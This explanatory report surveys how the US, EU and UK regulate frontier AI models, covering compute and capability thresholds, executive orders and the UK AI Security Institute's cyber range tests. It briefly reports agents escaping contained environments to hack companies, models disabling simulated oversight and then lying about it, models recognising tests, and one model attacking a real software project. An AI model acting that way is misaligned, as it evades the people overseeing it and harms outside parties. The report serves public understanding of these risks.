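# Government Concern about Frontier AI and the Regulation of the Most Capable Models

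## The concerns governments have about frontier models, and the controls open to them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Examples include the newest models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They write software, answer scientific questions and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer without supervision. Since 2023 governments have worried that the same abilities could help hackers, weapon makers and propagandists, or that developers could lose control of a model. The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have each responded with a different mix of laws, orders and voluntary agreements. Governments added rules in 2023 and 2024, then repealed or delayed several of them in 2025. In 2026 the US government introduced stronger controls.

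### Where the frontier lies

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave an early definition of frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. (A foundation model is one that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks.) The word "could" matters because nobody knows what a new model can do until someone has tested it, and some of the duties the paper proposed would apply before then.

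Four months later 28 countries and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which places the frontier at models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This boundary is designed to move, so a model that stood at the frontier in 2023 falls behind it once rivals release better ones, even though the old model is as dangerous as before. Anderljung and colleagues wanted regulators to refine the scope as they learned which training runs produce dangerous abilities, and conceded that their own wording was too imprecise for a law. Legislators turned to numerical thresholds because a company needs a line it can check itself against.

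### Five concerns and how the harm would come about

The closest thing to a common classification of the risks is in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, with nominees from over 30 countries. It sorts the risks into malicious use, where a person does harm with a model; malfunctions, where the model does something its makers did not intend; and systemic risks, such as job losses, which come from wide use across society. EU law uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. Cyberattack, weapons and manipulation belong under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions. The report has no separate category for access by rival states.

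Concern about cyberattacks has driven most of the policy of 2026. An attacker has to find a target, find a flaw in its software, write code that exploits the flaw, and stay in the system long enough to steal or destroy something. The main constraint is skilled labour, which a model supplies cheaply. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which one AI system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software, and a 2025 intrusion in which the attacker automated 80–90% of the work. They knew of no real attack that AI had carried out from start to finish, but their evidence stops before December 2025. By August 2026, *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) was following up reports that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments.

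The Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in June that advanced models could outpace cyber defences within months (CBS News, *AI on pace to bypass cybersecurity systems in months, not years*). Its advisory warned that AI makes it easier to become an attacker and makes the attacks themselves faster and more complex (The Straits Times, *AI cybersecurity risks*, 2026). Defenders can also use these models to find and patch flaws, so a rule that stops models from answering security questions hurts defenders too.

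Building a biological or chemical weapon takes knowledge, laboratory skill, equipment and regulated materials. A model can help with the knowledge and some of the skill, but it can't supply the materials. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. "Uplift" studies test whether novices get further with a model than with only the internet. Early studies found little or no effect. A later one, using models without safeguards, found that they helped substantially on tasks that stood in for the real ones. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each added safeguards to a new model because they could not rule out a danger, which is a weaker finding than showing one. The evidence may well stay limited, because a researcher who ran the realistic experiment could breach national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention.

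Governments worry that rival states will obtain or use frontier models. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file can remove the safeguards and use the model unobserved. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes it US policy to protect intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries". Developers have also caught groups with links to foreign states using ordinary access to write hacking tools, and when a developer publishes a model's weights (an open-weight model), a rival can download them. Testing does little to prevent any of this, so governments use security rules and export controls instead.

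The evidence for AI-driven misinformation and manipulation is stronger in experiments than in real-world use. A model can write persuasive text at almost no cost and argue with each reader individually. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues list, with nearly 77,000 participants, conversations with models moved opinions on policy issues by 12 percentage points. The experiment also suggests that each tenfold increase in training compute adds about 1.8 points of persuasive effect. Yet only about 1% of the content that social media users see flagged as misleading is AI-generated, and distributing a message often costs more than writing it. Of the five concerns, manipulation looks the least specific to frontier models, since an older model already writes adequate propaganda. Lawmakers disagree about it. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that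 the EU's code of practice addresses large-scale manipulation but that none of the US state bills it compared do.

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for it. The system must be able to plan, deceive and evade shutdown; it must tend to use those abilities against its operators' wishes; and someone must deploy it where it can do damage. The tendency could come from a malicious instruction or from training that went subtly wrong. In a small example of the second, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

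In other experiments, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. The same experts judged that the systems of 2025 lacked the abilities needed for a real loss of control. The break-ins of 2026 fell far short of a permanent loss of control, but they make that judgement harder to rely on because agents did leave the environments meant to contain them. Hiscott and colleagues add that OpenAI's agents had been communicating and collaborating beforehand.

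### The controls, from lightest to heaviest

Governments with these concerns can use controls ranging from requesting a document to ordering a model off the market. The list is ordered roughly by how much each control constrains the developer.

1. Disclosure. The developer publishes how it assesses and reduces risk, and releases the model when it likes. California's SB 53, whose text the AGORA database reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has more bite than that suggests, because a large developer must also comply with the framework it has published.
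2. Incident reporting. The developer tells an authority when something has gone wrong. In California it has 15 days, or 24 hours if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Release goes ahead as before.
3. Government or outside testing. Someone other than the developer examines the model for dangerous abilities, ideally before release (pre-deployment testing). This costs time and exposes secrets. CSIS recounts how drafters in both California and New York wrote in a duty of outside evaluation and then took it out again, while Illinois kept one.
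4. Binding safety standards. The developer must take specified measures, for instance to secure the weights or reduce a known risk, and a regulator can punish it for failing. It still needs nobody's permission to release.
5. Approval before release, or licensing. The default flips, and the model stays inside the company until an official says yes. Anderljung and colleagues discussed licensing for deployment and potentially for development, and OpenAI openly advocated licensing in 2023. Something close to it can arise with no law at all, if developers fall into the habit of waiting for a government's nod (de facto licensing).
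6. Restriction of who may use a model. The model stays on sale, but not to everyone. On June 12, 2026 the US government used an export-control directive to block access for non-US citizens to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.
7. Withdrawal. The government has a released model shut down. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, contained a shutdown duty, and CSIS found it in none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. It would do little about open-weight models, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

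These controls are ordered by legal force, which does not always match the burden they place on developers. A testing scheme without a deadline can delay a model longer than a licence that officials grant within a week.

### Compute thresholds

Most of these duties need a trigger, and the usual one is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. A compute threshold is an amount above which a duty applies. A standard approximation gives the figure:

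training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments the model learns from. The 6 arises because, for each parameter, training requires roughly two operations to run each token through the model (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to calculate how to correct that parameter.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below the threshold of 10^26 that the United States adopted in 2023. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100 chip performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed, so training Llama took the equivalent of about 200,000 such chips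 running at that speed for a week. The paper also estimates that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, it would grow from Llama's level to the US threshold in about eight months.

Training compute is a useful measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts, and an outsider such as a cloud provider can check it. A compute threshold also spares small companies, because compute is expensive. But compute is a poor measure of danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that capability is already an imperfect proxy for risk, and compute is one step further removed. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that better data and new model designs raise capability without extra compute.

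Improvements made after the main training run are a bigger gap in the compute measure. Heim and Koessler estimate that they can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, while fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, usually adds only about 1% to the count. They advised regulators to leave fine-tuning out of the count because it is impractical to measure. California includes it, though this barely changes the total. By 2026 Bengio and colleagues were reporting that gains came increasingly from these later stages and from letting models compute for longer when they answer, which a training total leaves out entirely. This weakens the case for regulating by training compute more than the older objection that algorithms are becoming more efficient.

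A fixed compute threshold also covers more models every year. In February 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) reported no known model above 10^26. By May 2026, CSIS, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, counted three (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5), plus around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) is 81 models above 10^26 and 165 above 10^25 by the end of 2028.

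These numbers may be unreliable. The same forecast had a median of seven models above 10^26 by the end of 2025. It also cites an Epoch AI count of 24 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024, more than CSIS found seventeen months later. A model's training compute does not fall over time, so the two counts must use different criteria or guesses. The three models that CSIS names do not include Mythos, whose reported ability to find thousands of software flaws alarmed the White House in April 2026.

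### Capability thresholds

Governments can instead test models for the abilities they fear. A capability threshold is a level of tested ability, say in breaking into a network, above which a duty or restriction applies. Executive Order 14409 uses this approach, with classified cyber benchmarks.

The drawback is that nobody can test a model before it exists, so a developer may learn that it is covered only after paying for the training run. Test results are also less reliable than they look. A low score may mean that the testers failed to draw out the model's full ability, and Bengio and colleagues note cases where outsiders with better supporting software reportedly got more hacking ability from a model than pre-deployment tests had shown. A high score can also mislead. One system finished in the top 3% of a high-school-level hacking contest but solved nothing in a professional one. Models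 have also become better at telling a test from real use, so good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence than it once was.

Capability tests also become less useful as models improve. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) described models surpassing the hacking benchmarks weeks before a US deadline for new testing standards. Once every new model gets nearly full marks on a test, a threshold on that test no longer separates one model from another. Heim and Koessler would use compute thresholds as an easy first filter and capability tests to decide what a developer must then do. That still seems the most sensible arrangement, provided the filter does not let a dangerous model through untested.

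### Regulatory risk

The concern for a developer or an investor is regulatory risk, which is the chance that government action delays, restricts or raises the cost of a model, multiplied by the resulting loss. In a hypothetical case where a three-month delay would cost a company $400 million and has a 10% chance of happening, the regulatory risk is $40 million. An estimate like this depends on three separate factors, which can change independently.

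The number of models a rule covers mostly affects the chance of harm. SB 53 places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained using more than 10^26 operations. CSIS estimated that this covered three models from two companies, while the EU's threshold covered about eighteen models.

The loss depends on how heavy the duties are. Publishing a safety framework takes some staff time. A rule that cut off every foreign customer could eliminate a large share of a model's revenue, even if it applied to only one or two models.

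No one can put sensible numbers into the calculation unless the controls are predictable. A compute threshold is relatively predictable, and SB 53 requires the officials who review its definitions each year to consider whether a developer can know before training that the law will apply. With a secret threshold, developers will find that hard to predict. Analysts at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) pointed out that Executive Order 14409 does not settle which factors make a model "covered" or how much of the reasoning will become public, and in August 2026 the White House chose not to publish its evaluation framework. Under the order, dated June 2, the testing provisions also cannot be read as authority for mandatory licensing. A developer relying on the text of the order would have put the chance of the directive against Mythos and Fable close to zero, but the directive came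 ten days after the order.

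## The 2023 US executive order and its repeal

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, was the first binding federal rule aimed at the most capable AI models. It required their developers to tell the government what they were training and to report their safety test results, but it gave no official the power to stop a release. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. Some of the policy continued after the repeal, mainly the parts that had been voluntary.

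### Calls for licensing, and promises instead

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee to regulate his own industry. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, suggested licensing or registration for anyone developing or releasing models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". In person he proposed a new agency that could grant licences and take them away. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* described this proposal as the centrepiece of his appearance, but opposed moving so fast. Senators from both parties, including Lindsey Graham and Richard Durbin, backed a federal AI agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

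Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, made the fullest argument for licensing that July. They argued that fining companies after the harm occurs is too late if the harm is very large, so they looked to industries such as drugs and aviation, where companies need permission before they can operate or sell a product. A developer would have to show that it had met safety standards before releasing a model widely. They also considered requiring a licence to train a model, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies use new models internally.

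The paper cautioned that licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the danger, and that regulators first needed proper standards and expert staff. It also warned that licences could concentrate power in the companies that held them, and that a regulator that depends on industry for expertise can end up serving industry. That last concern applies to the proposal itself, because people from the industry helped to write it.

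"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety," a July 2023 paper, suggested in an appendix that 10^26 training operations could be the threshold for defining a frontier model. Training at that scale would have cost around $100 million or more in computing alone. The appendix also suggested a formula for lowering the threshold as algorithms became more efficient. Biden's executive order used the same number three months later, without the formula.

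Congress passed no licensing law, and the White House settled for voluntary commitments from AI companies. On July 21, 2023, it announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made them. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reproduces the fact sheet, and the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists all eight commitments. The companies pledged to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), with attention to weapons, hacking and whether a model could copy itself. They also pledged to guard unreleased weights, share information about risks, reward people who found flaws, and publish what each major model could and could not do.

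Pledges about particular models covered only those more powerful than anything already on the market, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2. The pledges carried no penalties and did not provide for anyone to check compliance. The companies intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and the administration said openly that it wanted new laws. Eight more companies signed up in September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

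### Reporting under the Defense Production Act

Without a new law, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 to demand information from private companies. The act lets the president prepare US industry to supply the national defence. It authorises him to require reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony, including for studies of US industry's capabilities.

When the Commerce Department proposed detailed reporting rules in the Federal Register (2024), it explained why the government needed information about AI models. It said that makers of military aircraft, satellites and security software already used AI and would need stronger models to stay competitive. The government therefore had to know who was building such models, whether the models worked reliably, and whether an enemy could sabotage them. It also had to prepare for adversaries who used similar models to develop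 weapons.

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), applied to "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well at seriously dangerous tasks or could easily be modified to do so. It gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards, which was sensible because someone who stole the weights could remove them.

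The order also set numerical triggers, to apply until Commerce chose its own. The department's 2024 proposal kept most of them.

| What triggered a report | Order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations in training | Same |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | Same, through a separate survey |
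| Computing clusters | Capacity of 10^20 operations per second, links above 100 Gbit/s, one data centre | Capacity above 10^20 operations per second, links above 300 Gbit/s, no single-site condition |

The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, presumably because models of DNA and proteins are much smaller than chatbots and their subject is more directly related to the danger. The cluster limit applied to hardware that could produce a covered model. A cluster at the limit would need 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach the general threshold at its full rated speed, and about 29 days at 40% of that speed. It would take roughly 320,000 of the A100 chips that Heim and Koessler used in their calculation to build such a cluster. By dropping the single-site condition, Commerce would have stopped companies from avoiding a report by splitting a cluster between two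 buildings.

Developers above the model threshold had to report their current and planned training, who owned and held the weights, and how they protected the training and the weights from attack. They also had to report the results of red-team tests. Until NIST, the federal standards agency, wrote guidance on such tests, the results had to include anything the company had found on biological weapons, software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. This part of the order covered tests that a company had already run and did not require it to run any.

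Commerce sent a mandatory survey to developers on January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline. Under the proposed rule, a company would have had to email the department each quarter about any covered training run or cluster planned for the next six months, then answer detailed questions within 30 days. Once it had nothing more to report, it would have had to confirm that for seven further quarters. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds, and that the work would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. Commerce had not finalised the rule when Trump took office.

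### What the order could not do

The reporting provisions did not let officials block a model, even after an alarming report. They required no minimum test score and no waiting period before release, so a company could report that its model had performed dangerously well on a bioweapons test and release it the same day. A general licensing system would almost certainly have required an act of Congress. Under the proposed rule, the reports would have given officials up to six months' warning, which they could have used to negotiate with the developer or ask Congress for stronger powers.

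The order also covered foreign customers of US cloud companies. Export controls can stop a foreign company from buying advanced chips, but the company may still be able to rent them over the internet. Biden used a different legal basis for this part of the order, the president's emergency economic powers. He directed Commerce to propose rules requiring cloud providers to report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large model that could assist cyberattacks. Foreign resellers of US cloud services would have to verify their customers' identities and keep records of their names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses.

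The Commerce Department proposed the cloud rule in January 2024 but did not finalize it before Biden left office. The rule would have given the government information it lacked, although a determined buyer could have evaded it by using a front company or renting from a provider with no US connection.

For open-weight models, the order called only for a public consultation and a report to the president. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another part of Commerce, ran the consultation and reported in July 2024. It concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting the release of weights, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and build the capacity to act later. The drawback of this cautious approach was that if monitoring found a dangerous model, its weights would already be public.

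### The case for repeal

The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order on the grounds that it hindered innovation. Much of the order dealt with matters other than frontier models, including civil rights, workers, immigration and the labelling of AI-generated content, so not everyone who opposed the order objected to the reports it required.

The complaint about burden looks weak when applied to the reports. If 15 companies shared Commerce's 5,000 hours equally, each would spend about 330 hours a year, or roughly two months of one person's time, which is very little compared with a training run costing $100 million. A better objection is that the requirements might expand. Anderljung and colleagues had themselves warned of "regulatory creep", in which officials define dangerous capabilities more and more broadly, and the order let Commerce change the technical thresholds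 without returning to Congress.

The thresholds drew a separate complaint. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) objected that they could miss high-performing models while burdening open-source projects. The first concern now looks justified, since Mythos is missing from CSIS's list of models above 10^26. This is a reason to choose a better trigger, but it does little to show that the government should receive no reports.

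Supporters of repeal also argued that US companies were in a race with China and should not be slowed down. The order had not delayed any release, so repealing it could not speed up releases. Its questions about security may even have helped the US side, since a rival can catch up at low cost by stealing a model. However, a government file on every large training run and its defences would have been an attractive target for spies, and Commerce acknowledged that the information was "extremely sensitive".

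The most serious objection was legal. Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to keep industry supplying the country's defence, and critics doubted that it could authorize permanent safety reporting on commercial chatbots. Commerce could reply that the Act defines national defence to include homeland security and expressly allows studies of industry. The Act probably authorized the single survey of January 2024. It was less clear that it authorized quarterly reports with no end date, and no court had ruled on them by the time of the repeal.

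### The reversal of 2025

Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order as item (ggg) in a long list of Biden's orders in section 2 of Executive Order 14148 (Counsel Stack, *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*). Three days later, he signed another order directing officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and draw up an action plan for AI (Federal Register, 2025).

In February, Vice President JD Vance told the international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. In May, Commerce announced it was withdrawing a January rule that included an export control on the weights of some advanced closed models, as Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reported.

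The industry's position had also changed. Altman had been the best-known supporter of licensing, but he was no longer leading the call for it. He returned to the Senate that month, and Fortune (2025) contrasted his new testimony with his earlier testimony. He now wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Trump's election was probably not the only reason for the change, since OpenAI also faced far more competition than it had two years earlier.

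The US AI Safety Institute survived the order's repeal. The Biden administration had set it up inside NIST in November 2023 to develop tests for advanced models, and in August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to new models before and after release. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI remained responsible for making voluntary agreements with developers and testing their models, with a focus on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. It also became responsible for assessing foreign AI systems.

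*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, also combines deregulation with concern about the risks of frontier AI. CSIS notes that the plan opens by calling for the removal of "red tape and onerous regulation", but also says the government should be "at the forefront of evaluating national security risks in frontier models". The plan recommends investment in AI control and in better ways of testing models. CSIS regards these recommendations as continuations of earlier US policy.

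The Trump administration kept much of the Biden administration's interest in cyber and biological risk but dropped the legal duty to report. CSIS notes that Biden's order, which set a compute threshold, inspired the high training thresholds in US state bills. Dropping the reporting duty matters most when a developer does not want to cooperate, because CAISI can test a model only if the developer agrees, whereas Commerce could have demanded information from a company without any agreement.

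In practice, the largest US developers did agree to give the government early access to their models. A new executive order in mid-2026 formalized early access but kept it voluntary. By then, CAISI had added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

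## The United Kingdom: government testing without a binding law

In November 2023, a few days after Biden signed his order, the British government set up an institute to test frontier models by agreement with their developers. It gave the institute no legal powers. The United States fell back on the same arrangement in 2025. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised a law on the most powerful models but had not introduced one by December 2026, although its own testers were reporting that AI hacking abilities were improving faster than they had expected.

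### The Bletchley summit and the new institute

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. Countries including the United States and China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intentional or not, and were particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also agreed that developers had a strong responsibility to test their models, but the declaration did not legally require them to do so.

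On the second day a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading AI companies that governments should take part in testing new models before and after release. Sunak had argued the week before that companies should not mark their own homework. He was also in no hurry to regulate them, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. A testing body suited both views, since it would give the government its own evidence and let it decide about a law later.

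The AI Safety Institute (AISI) grew out of a taskforce that the government funded with £100 million earlier that year. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and is not a regulator, so it cannot demand access to a model, fine a developer or delay a release.

Companies were slow to let the institute test their models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not yet done so. By the end of that year, the institute and its US counterpart had tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release.

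In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. A few days earlier, Britain had joined the United States in declining to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, so the new name looked like an effort to stay close to the Trump administration. The frontier testing changed less than the publicity suggested, because AISI was already working on dangerous capabilities and it continued to study loss of control.

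### How AISI measures hacking ability

AISI has tested models' hacking ability since 2023 and has had to keep making the tests harder. It began by questioning chatbots, then moved to capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden flag. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

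To turn such results into a trend, AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then works out the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the answer was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. The first rate means growth of about 2.8 times a year and the second nearly six times. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, as AISI reported in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

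The exact doubling time is not very reliable. AISI timed human experts on a little over a third of the tasks and used experts' guesses for the rest. Only six tasks take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, a fairly low limit that understates what models can do. Without the cap, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a task length. The general direction is better supported, because data on software tasks from METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

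A real intrusion links dozens of steps across many machines, but short challenges test only one skill at a time, so AISI builds cyber ranges. These are simulated networks where a model must plan and carry out a whole attack and recover when something fails. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part before reaching that equipment.

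Within weeks, a newer version of the same model had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. Ten attempts is a small sample, and chance alone could produce a gap between three successes and six. Still, AISI concluded that a developer can noticeably change a model's abilities without announcing a new model. This matters for any rule on pre-deployment testing, because an institute that tests a model once, weeks before launch, may be describing a version that nobody will use.

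AISI qualified its April result. Its staff had planted a vulnerable route through The Last Ones for models to find, the range had no defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but said it could not tell how the model would do against a well-defended one.

### The hardened network

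AISI spent five months building a range, called Zero Energy, to answer that question. It simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. AISI planted no route this time, so a model had to find any way in for itself.

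On December 1, 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy the first time it was used. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes this as a rapid advance since April.

| | The Last Ones, April 2026 | Zero Energy, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Small, weakly defended | Hardened, with automated security controls |
| Planted route | Yes | No |
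| Human defenders | None | None |
| Starting point | Access to the network | More internal access than AISI intended, but no login credentials |
| Successes | Claude Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 attempts | GPT-6 Astra, 11 of 11 completed runs; GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12 |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though AISI thought it might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. Successful runs took a median of 42.6 hours and cost a median of $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The five hours in the headline refers to the fastest run, which cost about $50.

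Twelve successes in a row is strong evidence of a high success rate on this particular network, since a model with a true rate of 78% would do that only about one time in twenty. AISI also reported that both Astra models did original security research, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools. It had not seen this in its ranges before.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes test conditions that limit what the result shows about real companies. A setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so they were in the position of an attacker who already has a foothold. The result is therefore better evidence about moving through a network than about breaking into one, and AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version. No security team was watching, so nobody knows whether the models could have avoided detection.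 The test network was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. AISI also kept internet access off. In a July test with access on, Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project.

AISI tested both models with their cyber safeguards off, so its results do not show what a member of the public can do with them. OpenAI said it released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who want broader access. But testing without safeguards is more useful to a government, because safeguards offer no protection once someone steals the weights, and a rival developer might never add any. At $168 per success, cost would deter very few attackers who had such a model.

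AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13. On November 17 OpenAI published the model's system card, which describes its abilities and risks and gives it the company's highest cyber rating, "Critical". Thesis9 notes that AISI's results support the rating. But AISI had no power to overrule OpenAI's choice of rating, safeguards or release date. The official advice that followed was for potential victims of cyberattacks. In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh wrote that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

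### The promised bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for new laws, committed the government to seeking legislation for those developers. The accompanying list of bills included none on AI.

In November 2024 Kyle said that a bill the following year would make the voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration. In June it reported a further delay of at least a year, because Kyle now wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright. Broadening the bill probably made the safety measures harder to pass, since it tied a few duties for a few developers to a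 bitter dispute between AI companies and artists.

A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI law in September 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham was already pursuing an international agreement on AI. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that month that Burnham wanted Britain to act as an honest broker when it chairs the G20, the group of major economies, in 2027.

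Burnham gave the fullest account of this plan on November 30 to the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of the House of Commons committees question the prime minister. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, and said people must always keep control of it. On the same day, at Burnham's request, AISI published a letter on the growing risks. AISI found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

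Burnham's domestic measures were mild by comparison. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists a Cabinet committee on AI, which Burnham will chair, and another £500 million for testing frontier models and strengthening cyber defences. Burnham asked developers to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that he wanted international principles to come before a British AI bill.

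The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill places duties on organisations that might suffer cyberattacks. It sets stricter rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extends them to data centres. Once it passes, a water company will have to report a serious attack within 24 hours, but the bill places no matching duty on the developer of an AI model that helped the attacker.

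### The Manchester Compact and the Paris Call

Burnham wants the G20 to agree to a "Manchester Compact" with four parts. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to notice and step in when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors. AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

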